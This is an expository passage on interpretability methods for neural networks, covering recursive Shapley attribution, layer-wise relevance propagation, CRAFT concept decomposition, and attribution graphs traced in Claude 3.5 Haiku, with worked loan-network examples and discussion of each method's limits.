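With Shapley values, the recursive scores can disagree with the direct ones. Suppose network A's output passes through one more ReLU, so that it can't fall below zero, and an applicant has two car loans and one student loan, (2,1). The direct Shapley values are (−½, ½). Scoring the hidden units first and then dividing each unit's score among the inputs gives (−⅛, ⅛). Both pairs add up to the output of 0, but they differ because averaging over the orders in which hidden units are added is not the same as averaging over the orders in which inputs are added. Conductance avoids this disagreement because it follows a single path from baseline to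 input through all the layers at once.

### How quickly the scores multiply

A network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels might have 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units each and one output. For one image, a full recursion produces 98,500 scores: 100 for the last hidden layer, 10,000 for the layer below it, another 10,000 for the first hidden layer and 78,400 for the pixels. These scores combine along 784 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 784 million, paths from the pixels to the output.

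Keeping only the five largest causes at each step still leaves a tree with 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 nodes below the output. Some must be repeats, since the third step has 125 nodes for a layer of only 100 units, and merging the repeats gives a smaller graph. But each step also discards causes, so if the top five account for 80% of each unit's activation, the causes left after four steps account for only about 41% of the output.

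The full recursion also involves 301 separate attribution problems, one for the output and one for each hidden unit. The problem for the output is easy if the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. But a ReLU unit with 100 units feeding into it has $2^{100}$ subsets of causes, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a unit in the first hidden layer has $2^{784}$. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore infeasible for most of these problems, and software would have to estimate them from samples.

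Each step then uses the estimates from the previous one. If each of four steps can be off by 10% in either direction, a path's score may end up anywhere from 66% to 146% of its true value. Cancellation makes this worse. If the true scores of network A's hidden units are 2 and −2, estimates of 2.2 and −1.8 are each within 10%, but their total is 0.4 instead of 0.

This whole tree of scores explains only one image. Another image activates different units and needs a new tree, so ten thousand images would need 985 million scores. Researchers have found several ways to make the recursion manageable, but each loses some information.

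### Adding up the paths

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the heatmaps for spectral clustering, gives up the individual paths. It assigns the output's value to the output unit as its relevance, then lets every unit pass all of its relevance to the layer below. In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has to pass on. The fraction is $i$'s share of the total that $j$ received.

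*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ordinary LRP score of an input is a sum over walks, where a walk is a choice of one unit from every layer. Each walk's relevance is the product of the shares along it and the relevance of the output, and an input's score is the total for every walk that starts there. LRP adds up the relevance arriving at each unit before moving down a layer, so it never has to list the walks. In the digit network, a single backward pass sums over 784 million walks using each of the 98,500 shares only once. Statisticians use the same shortcut for chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before.

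The sum takes little computation, but it hides the cancellation that made recursion worth doing. The basic rule is also undefined for network A at (1,1), because the contributions reaching the output are 2 and −2, which makes the denominator 0. A common variant avoids this by enlarging the positive weights. If it doubles them, the contributions become 4 and −2, and the shares are 2 and −1. However, the output's relevance is 0, so every hidden unit and every input still scores 0.

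The usual mathematical justification for LRP is deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value at that point plus its slope times the distance moved. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this to one unit at a time, starting from a nearby "root point" where the unit has no relevance, so that the slopes and distances account for all of the unit's relevance. For $h_2$ at (1,1), one possible root point is (½,½), where the unit is just about to become active. Each input has moved by ½ and the slope is 1, so each input gets a relevance of ½. The point (1,0) is an equally legitimate root point, since $h_2$ is also zero there, but it gives all the credit to $x_2$. The root point is another baseline, and the method needs one for every unit.

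### Scoring chosen sets of units

Xiong and colleagues propose a normalized relevance measure to recover some of the paths. It scales the relevances of the walks to sum to 1, then defines the relevance of any set of units as the sum over the walks that pass through it. The measure follows the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative. The sum over walks through two given units is their joint relevance, and summing that over one of the units gives the relevance of the other.

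Take an applicant who has a full car loan and has repaid half of her student loan. Her input is (1,½), the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 0.5. Under the basic LRP rule, leaving out the constant in $h_2$, the four walks have these values:

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | −4/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Ordinary LRP gives only the last column, scaled by the output. With the new measure, an analyst can also compute any other entry, or the share of $h_1$'s relevance that comes from $x_1$, which is two thirds. Because the values in each layer sum to 1, the analyst can also compare units in different layers. Concept relevance propagation is a special case of this measure that fixes an input, a hidden unit and the output.

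To test the measure, Xiong and colleagues compared it with the effect of deleting units from two layers. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sets, their joint contribution is

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus S_1) - f(x \setminus S_2) + f(x \setminus S_1, S_2),$$

where $x \setminus S$ means running the network on $x$ with the units in $S$ removed. On a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between joint relevance and joint contribution was 0.95. Adding up the two sets' separate LRP scores gave 0.46. That comparison flatters the new measure, because a sum of separate scores was never meant to capture an interaction. The result for three layers matters more for recursion: the correlation fell to 0.45, although the sum of separate scores did far worse, at 0.01. For pairs of channels in VGG16, a much larger image classifier, it was 0.53.

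The analyst still has to decide which units to fix. The digit network has a million ways to choose one unit from each hidden layer, and the measure gives each combination a number but no description of what it represents. The measure also requires the output relevance to be positive. If that relevance is the network's output, as in the paper's main example, the measure can't be applied to network A's refused applicant, because her output is 0.

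### Splitting concepts into sub-concepts

*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, instead uses recursion to make concepts easier to recognise. It argues that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not what the network detects there. In one example, a standard image classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". A heatmap highlights part of the picture, while CRAFT finds two influential concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in images of the class "shovel", and people shovelling snow from their driveways typically wear ski pants.

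The method collects the images that a network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. It records the activations of one layer in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

$$A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in the layer and serves as a concept. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. To test whether the network uses a concept, the method randomly weakens the concepts and measures how much of the variation in the output each one causes.

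Recursion is useful when a person can't tell what a concept represents. Later layers tend to merge everything that belongs to the same class, so one direction may blend several recognisable things. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which the unclear concept is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This produces sub-concepts, which a person can split again. Concepts that are already clear don't need to be split, so the tree of concepts stays small.

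In experiments with people, the sub-concepts formed more coherent groups than the concepts they came from. Fel and colleagues also used Colin and colleagues' test, in which participants predict a classifier's output on new images. The method significantly improved participants' predictions in two of the three scenarios.

The drawback is that the tree no longer traces causes. A sub-concept is a pattern that occurs in an earlier layer when the concept is present. It may help produce the concept or only accompany it, and the factorisation doesn't measure how much it contributes. The factorisation also isn't always unique. It could divide network A's hidden layer into the two units or, as a sparse autoencoder would, into "one loan" and "both loans". Both divisions reproduce the activations exactly, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

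### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply the same causal recursion to different units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the version that most later work follows, and a companion paper led by Lindsey applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each of its layers has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and usually a feedforward network called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Building the graph for one prompt takes four steps.

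1. *Replace the MLPs.* Researchers train a transcoder, a network that imitates what the MLPs do but works through sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
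2. *Fix the prompt.* They run the model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the divisors it uses to rescale activations. They also add error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. On this prompt, the repaired model's output matches the original's exactly.
3. *Draw the edges.* The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.
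4. *Prune.* They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Freezing makes the edges easy to compute because each feature's input becomes a weighted sum. Each cause's contribution is then exact, with no need to average over $2^{100}$ subsets. Network A's 2 and −2 are edges of this kind.

Pruning requires a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting table, $M^2$ gives the influence along paths of two edges, $M^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

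$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so a single matrix inversion covers every path. Taking absolute values prevents opposite effects from cancelling. In network A at (1,1), each hidden unit supplies half of the output's absolute input, and each loan supplies half of each hidden unit's, again leaving out the constant. The influence of each loan is therefore ½·½ + ½·½ = ½, although its signed contribution is 0.

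About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the edges. *Circuit Tracing* gives these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
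| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the proportion of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as unexplained. So even for this short prompt, a graph small enough to read at a glance leaves almost half of those inputs unexplained. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

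The cross-layer design also shortens the recursion. When the model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, and its average path from prompt to output is 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read because it omits part of the mechanism.

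### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. After they grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes", the graph showed parallel routes. In the route for final digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 contribute to a feature that is active only for that combination, which then contributes to features for sums ending in 5. In other routes, which deal with size, features for numbers near 30 and numbers near 59 contribute to features for a sum of about 92. Near the output, the "about 92" and "ends in 5" features jointly favour 95.

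Relevance scores on the tokens could have shown only that both numbers mattered. The graph suggests how the model used them. If that is right, interfering with the final-digit route should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size. To test this, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their normal values and reran the model. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the rest of the final-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

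That answer keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiment confirms that there are two routes, but not precisely how they combine.

Features are also unusually easy to name in arithmetic, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature was active. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "6 + 9" as one for "sum ends in 5". Most features in a language model have no such complete set of inputs to test.

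### Whether the graph matches the model

The repaired model in step 2 reproduces the original output by construction, so matching outputs are not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Without the repairs, the transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded easy prompts, where the model was more than 80% confident.

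Interventions are therefore the main evidence. In the 18-layer model, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of deleting the first feature. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew over subsequent layers, and the predicted size of the effects became badly wrong. Errors build up in these graphs just as they do in a naive recursion, even though every edge is exact within the replacement model.

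The case studies are weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also held the attention patterns fixed. A graph implies predictions about every feature at every layer, but these tests check only a few of them, and only coarsely.

Many graphs don't lead to an interesting hypothesis. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. That figure is rough because "satisfying" is a judgement, but *Circuit Tracing* describes several kinds of failure that would explain why it is so low.

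Many of the gaps in attribution graphs come from attention, because a graph includes the information that attention moved but not why attention moved it. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how attention located the word that had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

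Error nodes can also hide the explanation. In one test, the model refused a malware request that the researchers had disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

Finally, a graph normally includes only active features, but an output sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Network A approves an applicant with one loan because $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not. Her graph shows a single path through $h_1$ and omits $h_2$, which would have led to a refusal if she had taken out a second loan. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining an invented answer means explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about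 a made-up "Michael Batkin". They had to know what to compare, since tens of millions of other features were also inactive.

### Summarising graphs automatically

A person takes one to two hours to read a graph, and spends much of that time sorting features into supernodes. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such features, researchers at several organisations have reproduced and extended the method. The manual step is still common, however. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also take images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

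*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to sort features into groups. The pipeline first describes each feature using five text examples that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then gives GPT-5 mini the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and has it name groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

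They tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using 100 questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify Texas and then produce Austin. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but ungrouped, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, which shows that the groups affected the model's answers as well as having plausible labels.

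This is good evidence that a language model can find a step researchers already expect, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar computations. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier work had found. The pipeline also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Another language model picked ten for human review, and Patel and colleagues judged two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied wrote "Fork", although the prompt mentioned only a highway that "begins to follow the North". When allowed to continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

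Patel and colleagues also compared their pipeline's groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with human-made groups and 81% of the time with the pipeline's groups of similar size. But this test measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it plays a single role in the computation.

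The distinction matters because the pipeline groups features by their descriptions, without using the attributions between them. In network A, $h_1$ is active when there are any loans and $h_2$ when there are two, so a sorter might reasonably put both under "loans". At (1,1) the group would contribute 2 − 2 = 0, and the summary would omit the two opposing contributions that recursive attribution revealed.

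Other methods group features by their behaviour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups them by how active they are on a set of related prompts. *ADAG* (2026) compares the attributions into and out of each feature over many examples and penalises groups that mix opposite effects on the output, which should put $h_1$ and $h_2$ in separate groups. Neither approach can make a graph useful if its features have no clear meaning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, likewise says that its own graphs are useful only if the features correspond to meaningful concepts.

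### From one prompt to many

An account of the whole model would need connections that hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues regard finding such connections as the goal of research on circuits and describe their own graphs as only locally valid. Comparing graphs is hard because the features change from prompt to prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the cases, and larger transcoders made the features narrower still.

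Part of every edge is nevertheless the same for all inputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains that the basic attribution between two transcoder features is the source's activation multiplied by a connection strength, and only the activation depends on the input. Collecting the connection strengths should therefore give a single graph for the whole model, without repeating the recursion for each input.

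In practice, most of the strengths are misleading. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together and the connection never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by weighting each connection $V_{st}$ by how often its ends are active together,

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

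where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, averaged over many inputs. Many more of the strongest connections then make sense. But if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. The filter removes exactly the kind of connection that local graphs also miss. The fixed strengths don't include routes through attention either, since attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt.

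The approach has worked best on addition. The researchers restricted the graph to features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. The resulting connections were mostly interpretable and generalised the graph for 36 + 59. For instance, features for "ends in 5" receive input from "6 + 9" and from "7 + 8". This is progress from explaining one input towards finding a rule, but it covers only one narrow task, which the researchers had to choose before they could filter the features. *ADAG* has a similar restriction, because its groups reflect the roles that features play over whichever examples an analyst supplies.

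Gauderis and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, with how the network is divided into parts. If it is divided badly, we can describe every part correctly and still understand little about the whole. They propose first rewriting the network as simpler parts that together compute the same function, then describing those parts. But a rewritten network can give the same outputs by a different mechanism, as network B does for the four possible loan applications.
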